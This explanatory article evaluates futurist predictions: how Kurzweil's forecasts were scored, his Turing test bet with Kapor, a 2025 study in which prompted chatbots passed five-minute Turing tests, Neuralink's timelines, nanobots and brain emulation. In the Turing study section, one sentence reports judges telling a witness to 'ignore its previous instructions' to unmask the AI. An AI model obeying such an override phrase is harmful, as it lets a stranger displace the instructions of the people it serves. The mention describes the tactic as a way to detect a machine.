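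Luu also objected that raters could skip any statement they liked. This is a serious problem for the 2009 results. By his count, the 172 statements received only 506 ratings, about three each, and most raters graded fewer than half of the statements. It matters much less for the 2019 results, where 24 of the 34 volunteers graded every statement. In the LessWrong reply, excluding nine people who had left substantial gaps did not change the counts.

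### Marking three sentences

Three of Kurzweil's predictions about computers in 2009 show how honest people can end up so far apart.

The first prediction is that portable computers would be dramatically lighter and thinner than the notebooks of ten years earlier. This was clearly correct, but it was a very safe prediction in 1999 because notebooks had been shrinking for years.

The second is that personal computers would come in a wide range of sizes and shapes and be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry". Kurzweil marked it correct, citing the phones and music players people carried in their pockets and a travel jacket with 18 pockets for gadgets. Most people would not say that a phone in a pocket is embedded in the jacket. The prediction was right about sizes and shapes, but on any ordinary reading it was wrong about clothing and jewelry.

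The third prediction was that people would typically have at least a dozen computers on and around their bodies, connected by a local network. Kurzweil marked it essentially correct. He imagined someone at a desk with a phone, a camera, a music player, a headset, a notebook computer and a printer, and noted that many of these devices contain more than one processor, which brought his count close to a dozen. But a printer on a desk is not really on or around anyone's body, and a well-equipped office worker may own more devices than is typical.

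Kurzweil counts all three of his predictions as correct. A scorer who splits the second prediction into two claims finds two true claims and two false ones, for a score of 50%. A scorer who fails any prediction that is partly false gives him one out of three, or zero out of two if the notebook prediction is excluded as too obvious.

A reader of Armstrong's results noticed that Kurzweil seems to use "common" and "typical" more loosely than most people do. Most people call something common if they wouldn't be surprised to see it, and typical if they would be surprised not to. Kurzweil seems to call something common if it is on sale, and typical if seeing it is unsurprising. He had predicted that telephones that translate speech would be commonly used by 2009, and he defended this by citing phone apps released that year, including one in October. He conceded that one could argue about "common".

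Kurzweil also defended the claim that three-dimensional chips were common in 2009, but his own report cites a forecast that one important type would have 6% of the semiconductor market by 2015.

### Credit for being late

Kurzweil's allowance for lateness, which let him count 12 "essentially correct" predictions as hits, raised his score only from 78% to 86%. Most of the gap between his score and the volunteers' comes from the 115 predictions he called entirely correct.

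Lateness matters more for individual claims. Kurzweil had predicted a supercomputer capable of 20 million billion operations per second by 2009. When a critic called this laughably wrong, he answered that IBM was building one and would start it up in 2012. He said it would be nearly eight times as fast as the world's fastest computer in 2010. If computing power doubles every year, an eightfold shortfall makes the prediction three years late, which is a good result for a forecast made a decade ahead.

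Kurzweil illustrates his general argument for leniency with Ramona, an AI character in a film he made. She fails the Turing test in 2029, so Kurzweil loses his bet with Kapor, but she passes in 2033. Kurzweil asks whose vision of the future would then have been right. He says his critics claim that he is off by centuries, or that machines will never pass, rather than that he is off by a few years.

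He has a point, since a forecaster who says 2029 for something that happens in 2033 has understood far more than one who says it will never happen. But Kurzweil says he began studying technological trends because most inventions fail through bad timing, and he wanted to know when to launch his own. For that purpose, a prediction that is four years early can be expensive. His rule also sets no limit on how late a predicted event may be, so he can keep calling the prediction essentially correct for as long as he expects it to come true soon.

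### Compared with other forecasters

As with Kahn and Wiener's list, a score of 30% or 42% means little without other people's guesses about the same statements. One of Armstrong's readers remembered noting in the margins which predictions he agreed with when he read the book in high school, and he offered to look for his copy. Notes like his from a few hundred readers would provide a very useful comparison.

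Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, looked at other forecasters in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*. He wanted to know whether futurists' poor reputation was a good reason to dismiss long-range forecasts about AI. He had Arb Research collect predictions from the non-fiction of three science-fiction writers, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, whom he chose because they were famous for their stories rather than for accurate predictions. The table covers predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead.

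| Writer | Correct | Incorrect | Ambiguous or near miss | Correct, leaving out the ambiguous | Correct, out of all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

Karnofsky was most impressed by Asimov, who wrote in 1964 that by 2014 people would use the screens of their telephones to study documents and read passages from books. Asimov also expected ground vehicles to hover a foot or two in the air. Karnofsky was much less impressed by Heinlein, who got only one of his 17 difficult predictions right, and placed Kurzweil somewhere between "mediocre" and "fine", too aggressive overall but with some notable hits.

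Luu thinks this is much too generous. Karnofsky's percentages leave out near misses, which Luu would count as misses. Arb also gave full marks to statements that could hardly have failed, such as one that computers "may well" be used to their fullest to foster creativity. Most of the writers' predictions had no date, so Arb usually had to estimate the time frame. Kurzweil gave dates, which made his predictions easier to prove wrong, so comparing his score directly with Asimov's would be unfair to him.

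Luu's own scores allow a better comparison because the same strict grader gave them all. He gave the physicist Michio Kaku 3% and the futurist Patrick Dixon 10%, and found several others too vague to score, so Kurzweil's 7% is ordinary for a futurist. Luu gave 50% to Steve Yegge, a programmer who had written about the future of his own industry, but he chose Yegge because he remembered his record as decent.

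Karnofsky and Luu agree about more than their tone suggests. Both think Kurzweil was far too confident, and neither believes the 86% figure. Karnofsky is asking whether such forecasts contain any useful information, and a hit rate of 30% or 40% on difficult questions is enough to show that they do. Luu is asking whether anyone should rely on a particular prediction, which would require a much higher rate.

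### What he got right and wrong

Kurzweil did best on software. By about 2020, computers could transcribe speech, translate conversations and caption them in real time, much as he had predicted. Few people in 1999 would have expected this from the speech and translation programs of the day, which used quite different methods. He also predicted that most portable computers would have no moving parts, at a time when they relied on spinning disks.

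Kurzweil's most celebrated success is less impressive than it looks, because he was describing something that millions of people already had. In 1990 he predicted that people would use portable computers to reach international networks of libraries and databases. He was right that such networks would spread, but John Rennie pointed out in IEEE Spectrum that the French were already using almost three million terminals in 1987 to look up telephone numbers, chat with strangers and do other everyday tasks.

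Kurzweil did worst on virtual reality. He expected that by 2019 people would wear glasses and contact lenses that beamed images onto their retinas, and would be able to immerse themselves fully in artificial surroundings. In 2005 he wrote that by the end of that decade, visiting a website would mean entering a virtual world. His predictions about materials, such as the one about nanotube circuits, failed too.

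It is sometimes hard to tell what Kurzweil was predicting about medicine. In the main text of his 1999 book, he says only that a new class of drugs that cut off a tumour's blood supply would help to reduce cancer. In a dialogue elsewhere in the book, a character from the future tells him that such treatments have eliminated most forms of cancer as a major killer. Kurzweil replies that he had not been willing to predict this. The prediction is hard to score because one of the two passages would have looked roughly right whatever happened to cancer.

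### Is he right but ten years early?

Some of Kurzweil's admirers say that his predictions for 2009 had mostly come true by 2019, so he is right about what will happen but a decade early. The translation apps fit this well, but Luu thought that several other things Kurzweil had expected by about 2010 still had not happened in 2022, including the near-disappearance of computer cables and the routine use of robotic legs that let paralysed people walk.

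Even if Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 had come true in 2019, that could mean either that every prediction is ten years late or that everything takes twice as long as he thinks, counting from 1999. With a fixed ten-year delay, his predictions for 2019 would come true in 2029 and those for 2029 in 2039. If everything takes twice as long, the same predictions would come true in 2039 and 2059.

The share of ratings that judged Kurzweil's predictions at least weakly true fell from 42% or 30% for the 2009 list to 24% for the 2019 list. If every prediction were ten years late, the two lists should have scored about equally badly on their due dates. The raters and the statements were different, so this is weak evidence, but it suggests that his errors grow the further ahead he looks. His prediction of a $1,000 computer that matches the brain also suggests this, since it looks set to be at least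 17 years late.

Most of Kurzweil's predictions are about things that stay true once they become true, such as a device existing or a technology being in wide use. Any forecaster's score on such predictions will rise over time as long as technology advances at all, so we can't use a rising score to judge whether his dates contained any information.

Kurzweil has also postponed some of his dates. In 2001 he predicted that by 2011 life expectancy would be rising by more than a year every year. Luu found that by 2016 he had changed the date to 2029, which was 13 years away, compared with 10 when he made the original prediction. By 2024 he was giving the early 2030s.

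### The bet with Mitchell Kapor

Kurzweil has kept to his prediction that a machine will pass the Turing test by 2029. He and Kapor made their bet on it in 2002, with the proceeds going to a charity of the winner's choice. Kapor bet against the machine because he thought it would not understand subtle human experiences and emotions.

*A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) sets out the rules Kurzweil and Kapor agreed on. Each man can sit on a three-person committee or appoint someone in his place, and together they choose the third member. The committee picks three judges and three human competitors, whom the judges may not know. Each judge interviews the computer and each human competitor by text for two hours, for a total of 24 hours. The computer and the human competitors may all invent their life stories.

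The computer has to pass two tests. First, at least two of the three judges must decide that it is human. If each judge independently has a probability *p* of deciding this, the computer passes with probability

3*p*² − 2*p*³

which is 50% when *p* is 50%, and 78% when *p* is 70%.

Second, each judge ranks all four candidates from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human). The computer's median rank must equal or exceed the median ranks of at least two of the three people. This requirement is demanding because judges who could not tell the candidates apart would rank them at random. Even a perfect imitation of a person could therefore easily fail, though its chance of passing would be better than even.

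A session must include at least three rounds of interviews and voting, but the published rules do not say how many rounds the computer must pass. The committee may have to decide this, preferably before anyone knows the results.

### The 2025 experiments

The best evidence so far about Kurzweil's chances comes from *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), by Jones and Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California, San Diego. They recruited 126 students and 158 paid online participants, who took turns as judges and witnesses. In each game, a judge chatted with a person and an AI system at the same time for five minutes, then had to choose which one was human. The researchers analysed 1,023 games.

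| System | Share of games in which judges chose it as the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, with a persona | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, with a persona | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, without a persona | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, without a persona | 36% |
| ELIZA | 23% |
| GPT-4o, without a persona | 21% |

The persona was a set of instructions to behave like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. With it, judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human more often than they picked the actual human. Jones and Bergen included ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, to check that the judges were not just guessing.

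This is far stronger evidence than the University of Reading had in 2014. The researchers stated their hypotheses in advance, tested two separate groups of people and had judges compare the machine directly with a person. GPT-4.5 passed the Turing test as it is usually defined, but the conditions were much easier than those of the bet.

| | Kapor bet | Jones and Bergen |
|---|---|---|
| Length of interview | 2 hours with each candidate | 5 minutes for both conversations |
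| Judges | 3, chosen by a committee | Students and paid online participants |
| Human competitors | 3 | 1 |
| Judge's task | Decide whether each candidate is human, and rank all 4 | Choose which of 2 is human |

The bet allows invented life stories, so the persona would not be a problem, but the short length of the games might be. The median game had eight messages, and in 61% of games judges made small talk about topics such as the witness's job or day. Judges were most accurate when they said something strange to see how the witness would react, or tried a known trick such as telling it to ignore its previous instructions, but few did either. A carefully chosen judge with two hours could try both many times and check whether the witness's answers stayed consistent.

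Practice may also help judges. *Identity from the Outside* (2026), a paper on AI copies of people's personalities, cites evidence that experienced judges and people familiar with language models are better at detecting machines. But Jones and Bergen found no consistent advantage for people who knew more about language models or used chatbots more often, so it is unclear how much better the committee's judges would be. *Identity from the Outside* also says researchers have almost never tested long conversations.

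Kurzweil has reason to agree that five minutes is too short. When the University of Reading announced its result in 2014, The Daily Dot quoted him as saying that a program was highly likely to fool naive judges in such a brief period. On his website he wrote of an era of "premature announcements". If he applies the same standard to the 2025 result, he has not won yet.

Kurzweil's position is still much better than it looked in 2002. A machine has passed as human in five-minute conversations, which Kapor thought no machine could do, and Kurzweil has until the end of 2029 for one to do so for two hours.

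### Human-level intelligence by 2029

Kurzweil has long treated passing the Turing test and reaching human-level intelligence as the same milestone. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* quotes him as writing in 2005 that computers would pass the test by the end of the 2020s, "indicating intelligence indistinguishable from that of biological humans". If he is right that the two are the same, his winning the bet would also establish that AGI had arrived.

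The 2025 experiments give good reason to doubt it. GPT-4.5 had the same knowledge and reasoning ability in every game, yet its success rate doubled when the researchers told it to act like a shy young person. Judges tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12% of games, and the most common reason they gave for their verdicts was how the witness wrote. Some judges correctly identified the human because that witness did not know something, so seeming too clever could count against a machine.

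Two-hour interviews would test much more than this, but only through conversation. A system could win the bet without being able to run a business or complete a month-long research project. It might also be able to do both and still lose, because it was too knowledgeable or too polite to pass as human. The committee will rule only on the Turing test, so even if Kurzweil beats Kapor, people could still disagree about whether he was right about AGI.

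Kurzweil's date of 2029 is early by researchers' standards, but it is within the range they take seriously. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, researchers as a group gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 10% chance of arriving even earlier, by 2027, though many of them would have given 2029 a low probability.

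## Predictions that people will merge with machines

Kurzweil's other famous prediction is that people will have merged with machines by 2045. The Romanian news agency Mediafax set out the stages in an article about him. By the end of this decade, it would be possible to simulate particular individuals from the traces they leave online. In the 2030s, brain–computer interfaces and nanobots, robots small enough to travel through the bloodstream, would add artificial parts to people's thinking. In the 2040s and 2050s, people would have minds millions of times more powerful than today's. The article mentions Neuralink, Elon Musk's brain-implant company, just before the nanobots, so readers could easily mistake Neuralink's implants for the first stage of the same technology.

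Predictions that people will merge with machines involve three technologies, and progress on one does little for the others. Implants are electronics that a surgeon places in the skull, and some paralysed people already use them. Nanobots would have to reach the cortex, the brain's outer layer, through the blood and connect it to remote computers. For whole brain emulation, researchers would slice up a dead brain, photograph the slices and build a working computer model from the pictures.

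### Musk's timetable for implants

In 2017 Musk explained Neuralink's plans to Tim Urban, who writes the blog Wait But Why. He complained that people have to squeeze their ideas into an "incredibly low data rate called speech or typing", as Fortune (2017) reported, and said that two people with implants could exchange the ideas uncompressed. Entrepreneur quoted him as aiming to sell a product for severe brain injuries, such as those from strokes, "in about four years", or around 2021. He said people with no disability would be able to use the technology in "about 8 to 10 years", or around 2025 to 2027, according to Futurism's *Here’s Everything You Need to Know about Elon Musk’s Human/AI Brain Merge*.

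Musk said the later date depended heavily on regulators and on how well the devices worked for disabled people. MIT Technology Review's *With Neuralink, Elon Musk Promises Human-to-Human Telepathy. Don’t Believe It* repeated the timetable and answered, "And I say it's not going to happen."

The medical product is much easier to build than the telepathy. To help a paralysed person, electrodes have to sit close enough to neurons to pick up their electrical pulses, and stay there for years. Software has to learn which patterns of pulses go with which intended movements. Exchanging uncompressed ideas would need electrodes that read thoughts instead of intended movements, and others that write into the listener's brain. It would also need a way to translate between two brains that have stored their knowledge differently, which nobody knows how to do.

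At the end of November 2022, Musk said Neuralink aimed to put its device in human patients within six months, according to Fortune (2022). Noland Arbaugh, an American paralysed from the neck down, became the first recipient fourteen months later, on 28 January 2024. A surgeon removed a circle of his skull, and Neuralink's robot sewed threads carrying electrodes into his motor cortex, the brain area that controls movement.

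Neuralink's own counts show how the trials have grown since.

| Date | People with a Neuralink implant |
|---|---|
| January 2025 | 3 |
| September 2025 | 12 |
| January 2026 | 21 |
| November 2026 | 30 or more |

UCLH BRC's *Seven patients now participating in Neuralink trial*, a page from the London hospital that did the operations, confirms at least part of this. It reports seven operations between October and December 2025.

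### What the implants can do

Neuralink's results for paralysed people are impressive. Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* collected the company's published figures up to the end of October 2026, including pointing speed, which engineers measure in bits per second. Someone who correctly picks one of 1,024 equally likely squares every second transmits 10 bits per second, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. An able-bodied person using a mouse averages 8 to 10 bits per second. Several participants have reached that range, and one beat it in his first week. Participants also typed up to 40 words a minute by imagining moving their fingers, and one man fed himself with a robotic arm.

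In the best-known failure, threads pulled back from Arbaugh's brain tissue. *21 People Have Brain Chips. Here's What Actually Happened to Them* (Blackwell, 2026) reports that he lost 85% of the implant's 1,024 electrodes. Neuralink made changes and reports a better signal in 18 of the next 20 participants, with no serious adverse events caused by the device. These are the company's own figures, and "up to 40 words a minute" is a best result, not a typical one.

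For someone who can already use a mouse, though, the implant offers almost nothing. So far, implants don't provide the extra bandwidth Musk promised healthy people. A healthy person who had the operation today could expect to point about as fast as before and type about as fast as an ordinary typist. Speaking, at around 150 words a minute, is nearly four times as fast as typing at that speed.

Arbaugh's implant reads signals from his motor cortex and moves a cursor. Any chatbot he talks to runs on a computer outside his head, as it does for other users. This is easy to miss in coverage of the patients. Life, the magazine that printed Darrach's article about a thinking robot in 1970, put Arbaugh on its cover. Vance writes in *The Merge* that while other people talk to AI through chat windows, Arbaugh would have it "fused right into his brain".

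No trial is testing Neuralink's implant in people without a disability. The company's *Clinical Trials* lists two active studies, one for people with quadriplegia and one for people with severe speech impairment, and an upcoming study for people with severe vision loss. Contrary Research, which profiles companies for investors, says Neuralink plans to explore enhancing healthy people later. In 2022 Musk said he was willing to have an implant himself once human testing began (Bove, 2022, *Elon Musk says he will test out his own brain implant*), but neither active study would accept him.

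On 31 December 2025, Musk set another deadline, saying that Neuralink would start "high-volume production" in 2026 and move to an "almost entirely automated" operation, as quoted in Becker's Hospital Review's *Elon Musk*. (The Reuters story carried in Newsmax's *Musk* (2025) omits "almost".) Neuralink may be building implants faster than surgeons use them, but the patient counts don't indicate high volume. It added nine people between September 2025 and January 2026. If "30 or more" means close to 30, it added about nine more over the next ten months.

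In November 2026 Neuralink announced that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared its first pivotal trial, the kind of study a company uses to seek approval for sale. People with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement, may be eligible. Silverman notes in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that clearance for a trial is not approval of the implant, and that the company has not said how many people will take part or when the trial will end. The medical product is therefore at least five years late. The latest predicted date for a product for healthy users is spring 2027, and meeting it would take something extraordinary.

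Implants of this type record at most about 1,000 neurons at a time, according to Schons in *Building Brains on a Computer*, and the brain has 86 billion. More electrodes would help, but inserting threads damages tissue, so surgeons can't simply add millions of them. Neuralink is looking for ways around this. Inside BCI's *Neuralink is granted a US patent on a brain interface* (2026) describes a design in which neurons grown outside the body would be laid on the cortex and grow into it. Electrodes or a camera would read those neurons, and light would send signals back. The patent doesn't show that the design works in a person.

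### Nanobots in the capillaries

Kurzweil's nanobots would not require surgery. As the Hungarian outlet Origo described the idea, they would travel through the capillaries, the body's narrowest blood vessels, to the cortex and connect it directly to the cloud. Kurzweil expects this in the 2030s, and he told the Guardian that it would expand human intelligence a millionfold by 2045.

Nobody can judge whether the millionfold claim comes true, because intelligence has no unit in which a millionfold increase could be measured. Computing power would grow about a millionfold between 2025 and 2045 if it doubled every year, as Kurzweil usually assumes, though he may have reached the figure some other way. Having access to more computing power also isn't the same as being more intelligent. Someone with a phone can already use a data centre, but people don't count the data centre's computing power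 as part of her intelligence.

Medicine already uses very small devices, in a loose sense. Doctors inject fatty particles that carry drugs or mRNA vaccines into cells, and researchers have used magnets to steer experimental particles through animals. These particles drift or follow the magnet, and have no further function once they release the drug. Kurzweil's nanobots would have to position themselves near a neuron, stay there for years, detect its signals and exchange data with a computer outside the head.

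Getting a nanobot into position is hard because of the blood–brain barrier. The cells lining the brain's capillaries fit together so tightly that most large molecules and particles cannot pass from the blood into brain tissue. A nanobot could stay in the capillary and record neural signals through the wall, but the signals are weaker there. A capillary is also barely wide enough for a red blood cell, so a device that got stuck could cut off the blood supply to nearby neurons. A nanobot that crossed the barrier would have to avoid leaving it open to infections. The liver and immune cells remove foreign particles from the blood, and brain tissue tends to form scars around foreign objects.

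Power is a problem of arithmetic. Suppose there is one nanobot for each of the brain's 86 billion neurons, and that together they may give off one watt of heat, a twentieth of what the brain itself produces. Each then has

1 watt ÷ 86 billion ≈ 12 trillionths of a watt

to sense, compute and transmit with. A quartz watch uses nearly 100,000 times as much. The nanobots would also produce a great deal of data. Schons assumes 200 measurements per neuron per second, which comes to 17.2 trillion measurements a second for a whole human brain. They would have to leave the skull by radio, light or sound, from transmitters so small that an ordinary radio antenna would hardly work.

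Kurzweil could reply that merging doesn't require a nanobot at every neuron. With a million nanobots, each could have a millionth of a watt, about as much as the watch uses, and the data would fall to 200 million measurements a second. This makes the engineering far more plausible. But the nanobots would reach only one neuron in 86,000, and it is not obvious that so few connections would be enough to merge a mind with a machine.

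The best argument for nanobots is that white blood cells are small, travel through capillaries, draw their energy from the blood and sometimes cross into the brain. Physics evidently allows machines that do these things, but that doesn't mean engineers can build one within fifteen years, let alone one with a radio. The nearest existing device in people, made by the company Synchron, is far cruder. Its electrodes can be placed in a blood vessel of the brain without opening the skull, but they sit on a mesh tube much too large for a capillary.

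### Copying a brain

In 2008 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom published a roadmap for whole brain emulation, then a largely theoretical idea. The most thorough update is *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025). It keeps the roadmap's distinction between a simulation, which produces the same outputs as a brain, and an emulation, which produces them by reproducing the causes inside the brain at a chosen level of detail.

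Their example is a language model trained on someone's diary, which might imitate her style and opinions very well. But if asked about a childhood memory she never wrote down, it would probably invent an answer, while an emulation would either have the memory or report that it was missing. Kurzweil's copies of people based on their messages and photographs, which he calls "You 2", would be simulations in this sense. They may well arrive when he predicted, since chatbots can already imitate people, but they would not be evidence that uploading is close.

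Emulating a brain takes three steps. Researchers first record the activity of neurons in a living animal. After the animal dies, they slice its brain into sections tens of nanometres thick, image them, and trace every neuron and synapse to produce a wiring diagram called a connectome. Then they build a computer model with that wiring and adjust it until its activity matches the recordings. The second step destroys the brain, so people who uploaded themselves this way could not go on living in their bodies, which makes "merging" a poor description of the process.

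### From a cubic millimetre to a brain

Connectomes are where the field has made its clearest progress.

| Animal | Neurons | Largest part mapped at the level of synapses |
|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 302 | Whole nervous system |
| Fruit fly | About 140,000 in the brain | Whole brain |
| Mouse | 70 million | 1 mm³ of cortex, 0.2% of the brain |
| Human | 86 billion | About 1 mm³ of cortex, 0.00007% of the brain |

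The mouse block contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. In the human block, people have fully checked only 104 neurons out of roughly 16,000 cells. (One table in the report gives the human block as 0.000001% of the brain, which must be a slip, since it would make the brain about 100 litres.)

A human brain has a volume of about 1.4 million cubic millimetres, so researchers would have to map 1.4 million blocks like the first. Going from one block to a whole brain takes a little over 20 doublings. Researchers published the human block in 2024. If the largest mapped volume doubled every year, it would reach a whole brain in about 2044, and if it doubled every two years, in about 2065. Images of the whole brain would fill 2 to 2.8 billion terabytes. Zanichelli and colleagues cite compression methods that shrink such data by up to 128 times, which would still leave at least 16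 million terabytes.

Money could be a bigger obstacle than storage. The first worm connectome cost about $16,500 per neuron to reconstruct, while recent work on small animals costs about $100 per neuron. At that price, reconstructing all the neurons in a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. For rodents, whose neurons are larger and more branched, proofreading alone costs about $1,000 per neuron.

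These prices may fall quickly. In 2023 a Wellcome Trust report estimated that mapping a whole mouse brain would take up to 17 years and that the proofreading would cost $7–21 billion. Schons, who led the 2025 report, found the idea of brain emulation absurd when he read this. He now thinks it possible to map a mouse brain in about five years for $100 million, though later in the same essay he puts the first one in the low hundreds of millions. He gives three reasons for changing his mind:

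- Researchers can swell brain tissue to twenty times its size with an absorbent polymer, so ordinary light microscopes can show details that used to require electron microscopes.
- Protein "barcodes" give each neuron its own colour, which makes it easier to follow.
- PATHFINDER, a Google program that traces neurons, reduces human proofreading by about 80 times.

This is the optimists' strongest evidence, because proofreading was by far the largest cost and software can now do much of it. But no one has mapped a mouse brain at the new price. Schons multiplies the mouse figure by about a thousand to estimate the cost for a human brain at $100 billion.

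### Why a map is not enough

Computing power is no longer the main obstacle. In 2024 researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons on 14,000 graphics chips. The model ran at 1/120 of real speed and covered about five minutes of brain time. But the team had to guess the wiring from an MRI scan of one researcher's brain, which was about a million times too coarse to show single cells, and gave each neuron only a tenth to a fifth of its real number of synapses. Like Kurzweil's $1,000 computer, the simulation shows that hardware with roughly the capacity of a brain isn't enough to reproduce one.

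A connectome supplies some of the contents. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, explains how Philip Shiu and colleagues turned the fly's connectome into a working model in 2024. Each model neuron adds up its inputs and fires when the total crosses a threshold. The input to neuron *i* is

*g* × (*A*ᵢ₁*s*₁ + *A*ᵢ₂*s*₂ + *A*ᵢ₃*s*₃ + …)

where *A*ᵢⱼ is the number of synapses from neuron *j* to neuron *i*, with a minus sign if *j* has a calming effect, and *s*ⱼ is 1 when *j* fires and 0 when it doesn't. The constant *g* is the same for the whole brain, and Shiu's team found it by trial and error. They also gave every neuron the same threshold and timing. Despite these simplifications, activating the model's sugar-sensing neurons set off the neurons that a real fly uses for feeding. Wiring evidently carries a lot of information.

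The connectome shows how many synapses connect two neurons, but not how strong or slow each synapse is, or how each neuron behaves electrically. It also leaves out most of the chemical signals that change a brain's behaviour when the animal is hungry, frightened or asleep. Researchers can only fill these gaps by recording neurons' activity, and no one has yet recorded more than 90% of the neurons in any animal at once. The best recordings cover about half the neurons in the worm and about 1% of those in a mouse.

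Kurzweil's method gives a rough idea of how long better recordings might take. By Schons's figures, researchers in the 1980s could record perhaps five cells 200 times a second, and they can now record a million cells 20 times a second, which is 20,000 times as many measurements per second. Recording a whole human brain would take another factor of 860,000, or about 55 years at the same rate of growth. This estimate is optimistic because the million cells were in mice, and imaging them involves genetically altering neurons and opening the skull so that a microscope can be used.

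Zanichelli and colleagues accept that nobody is likely to record a whole mammalian brain this way in the foreseeable future. They plan to study small animals in which researchers can measure both wiring and activity, learn rules for predicting one from the other, and apply those rules to larger brains. Probably the most important open question in the field is whether the rules will carry over from a fish to a person. Schons himself calls the approach speculative.

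### The fly that nobody uploaded

In March 2026, the San Francisco company Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walked around a sandpit, cleaned itself and ate banana. Its chief executive, Michael Andregg, wrote on X, "We've uploaded a fruit fly." Futurism repeated the claim as fact in the headline "Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body."

Eon Systems' technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is much more careful. Eon had joined Shiu's brain model to an existing virtual fly body with controllers already trained to walk like a fly. Every 15 milliseconds, events in the virtual world activated sensory neurons in the model, the activity spread, and software translated the activity of a few chosen output neurons into commands such as "forward" or "groom". Eon wrote that it had chosen some of the links between brain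 and body by hand, and that the activity in the visual system was somewhat "decorative".

Preserving Hope's *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* explains that the video proves little because a short script that made the body groom when dusty, eat when it touched sugar and otherwise walk would have produced nearly the same film. In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe, Hu and Tuthill (2026) then connected the brain wiring of a worm, which has no legs, to a virtual fly body and trained a neural network to translate between them. The result walked very much like a fly, but they called it biologically meaningless. Realistic walking therefore can't show that anyone has copied a fly.

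Supporters of uploading objected too. Kenneth Hayworth, president of the Brain Preservation Foundation, had advised Eon not to claim an upload without very good evidence, according to Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?*. Andregg replied to critics that uploading comes in degrees. If so, Shiu's 2024 model was already a partial upload, two years before Eon's announcement. Shiu, now Eon's head of engineering, conceded in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* that the system was "not a full blown copy of a fly".

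The same thing happened on a larger scale in September, after researchers released a connectome of a male fly that includes the nerve cord, the fly's version of a spinal cord. Eon's model had no nerve cord. Within days, people on X were posting demonstrations of the "fly brain" playing video games. Mineault found that most of the demonstrations he could check did not connect sensation to movement through the connectome. The fly that played the rhythm game Beat Saber, for example, had overlearned a single song and made little use of what it saw.

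### Decades, or much longer

Sceptics often cite the worm C. elegans, which has only 302 neurons. Researchers published its wiring in 1986, but no one has yet made a convincing digital version. Schons replies that the worm is harder to record than some larger animals, because its head swings nearly twice its own width every second as it crawls and microscopes lose track of its neurons. This is a good explanation for the lack of a digital worm, but it also suggests that the next animal may be difficult for some unexpected reason.

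Earlier projects give another reason for caution. The Blue Brain Project set out in 2005 to simulate a rodent brain, and the European Union's Human Brain Project took up related goals in 2013, with about €1 billion in funding over a decade. Schons writes on the website of the State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 that several of Blue Brain's original goals proved harder to reach than expected. But he adds that in 2005 nobody had mapped an insect brain or built a computer model of even a worm, and that both now exist.

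He expects an accurate emulation of a fly or a young zebrafish in three to eight years, a mouse in the 2030s and a human brain by the late 2040s, for tens of billions of dollars. The dates for larger brains assume that the smaller emulations succeed and that somebody pays. He also says the human date could slip by 20 to 50 years, so his forecast runs from the late 2040s to about the end of the century. The Allen Institute in Seattle puts human emulation "a few decades away", but one of its scientists co-wrote the 2025 report, so this is not independent support.

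Even if the first human emulation arrives by the early date, Schons expects it to be a generic human brain that combines data from many brains and has no particular person's memories. That would disappoint anyone hoping to live on in a computer. Most public predictions of uploading involve transferring a whole identity, which Schons describes as a further step up "the speculation ladder".

### Claims and due dates

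The statuses are as of November 2026.

| Claim | Due | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Musk, 2017: an implant on the market for severe brain injuries | About 2021 | Missed. No regulator has approved a Neuralink device |
| Musk, 2017: implants usable by people with no disability | 2025–2027 | Almost certain to miss. No trial in healthy people |
| Musk, 2022: first human patient within six months | Mid-2023 | Happened about eight months late |
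| Musk, 2025: high-volume production and almost fully automated surgery | End of 2026 | No sign in patient numbers, which total 30 or more |
| Eon Systems, 2026: emulation of a mouse brain within two years, as reported in The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* | March 2028 | Open. Largest mapped block is 0.2% of a mouse brain |
| Kurzweil, 1999: high-bandwidth connections to the brain | 2029 | Open. The best implants match a computer mouse |
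| Schons, 2026: accurate emulation of a fly or young zebrafish | About 2029–2034 | Open. The fly has a wiring diagram and simplified models |
| Kurzweil: nanobots connect the cortex to the cloud | 2030s | Open. No such device exists |
| Kurzweil: intelligence expanded a millionfold | 2045 | Cannot be scored as stated |
| Schons, 2026: emulation of a generic human brain | Late 2040s, or 20–50 years later | Open. About one part in 1.4 million mapped |

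## Predictions by company leaders and famous scientists

People had to wait ten or twenty years to check Kurzweil's 1999 predictions. Company leaders often make predictions for the following year, so the public can check them quickly. When a prediction fails, it matters whether the machine can't do the job or can do it but few people use it. Sometimes the prediction is worded too loosely to tell which.

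### Musk's moving date

Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and founded the AI company xAI, told the New York Times in 2020 that AI would be vastly smarter than humans "less than five years from now", according to AGIRecord. In 2023 he said AGI would arrive by 2029, Cheddar reported. He moved the date up in 2024, posting that AI would "probably be smarter than any single human next year", according to Inquirer's *Elon Musk: AI will be smarter than humans in 2025* (2024).

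In an April 2024 interview with Nicolai Tangen, who runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund, Elon Musk said that if AGI means "smarter than the smartest human", it was "probably next year, within two years" (HeraldLIVE, *AI will be smarter than smartest human next year, says Tesla’s Musk*, 2024). *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year* (Morris, 2024) reported that his forecast in the same interview was the end of 2025.

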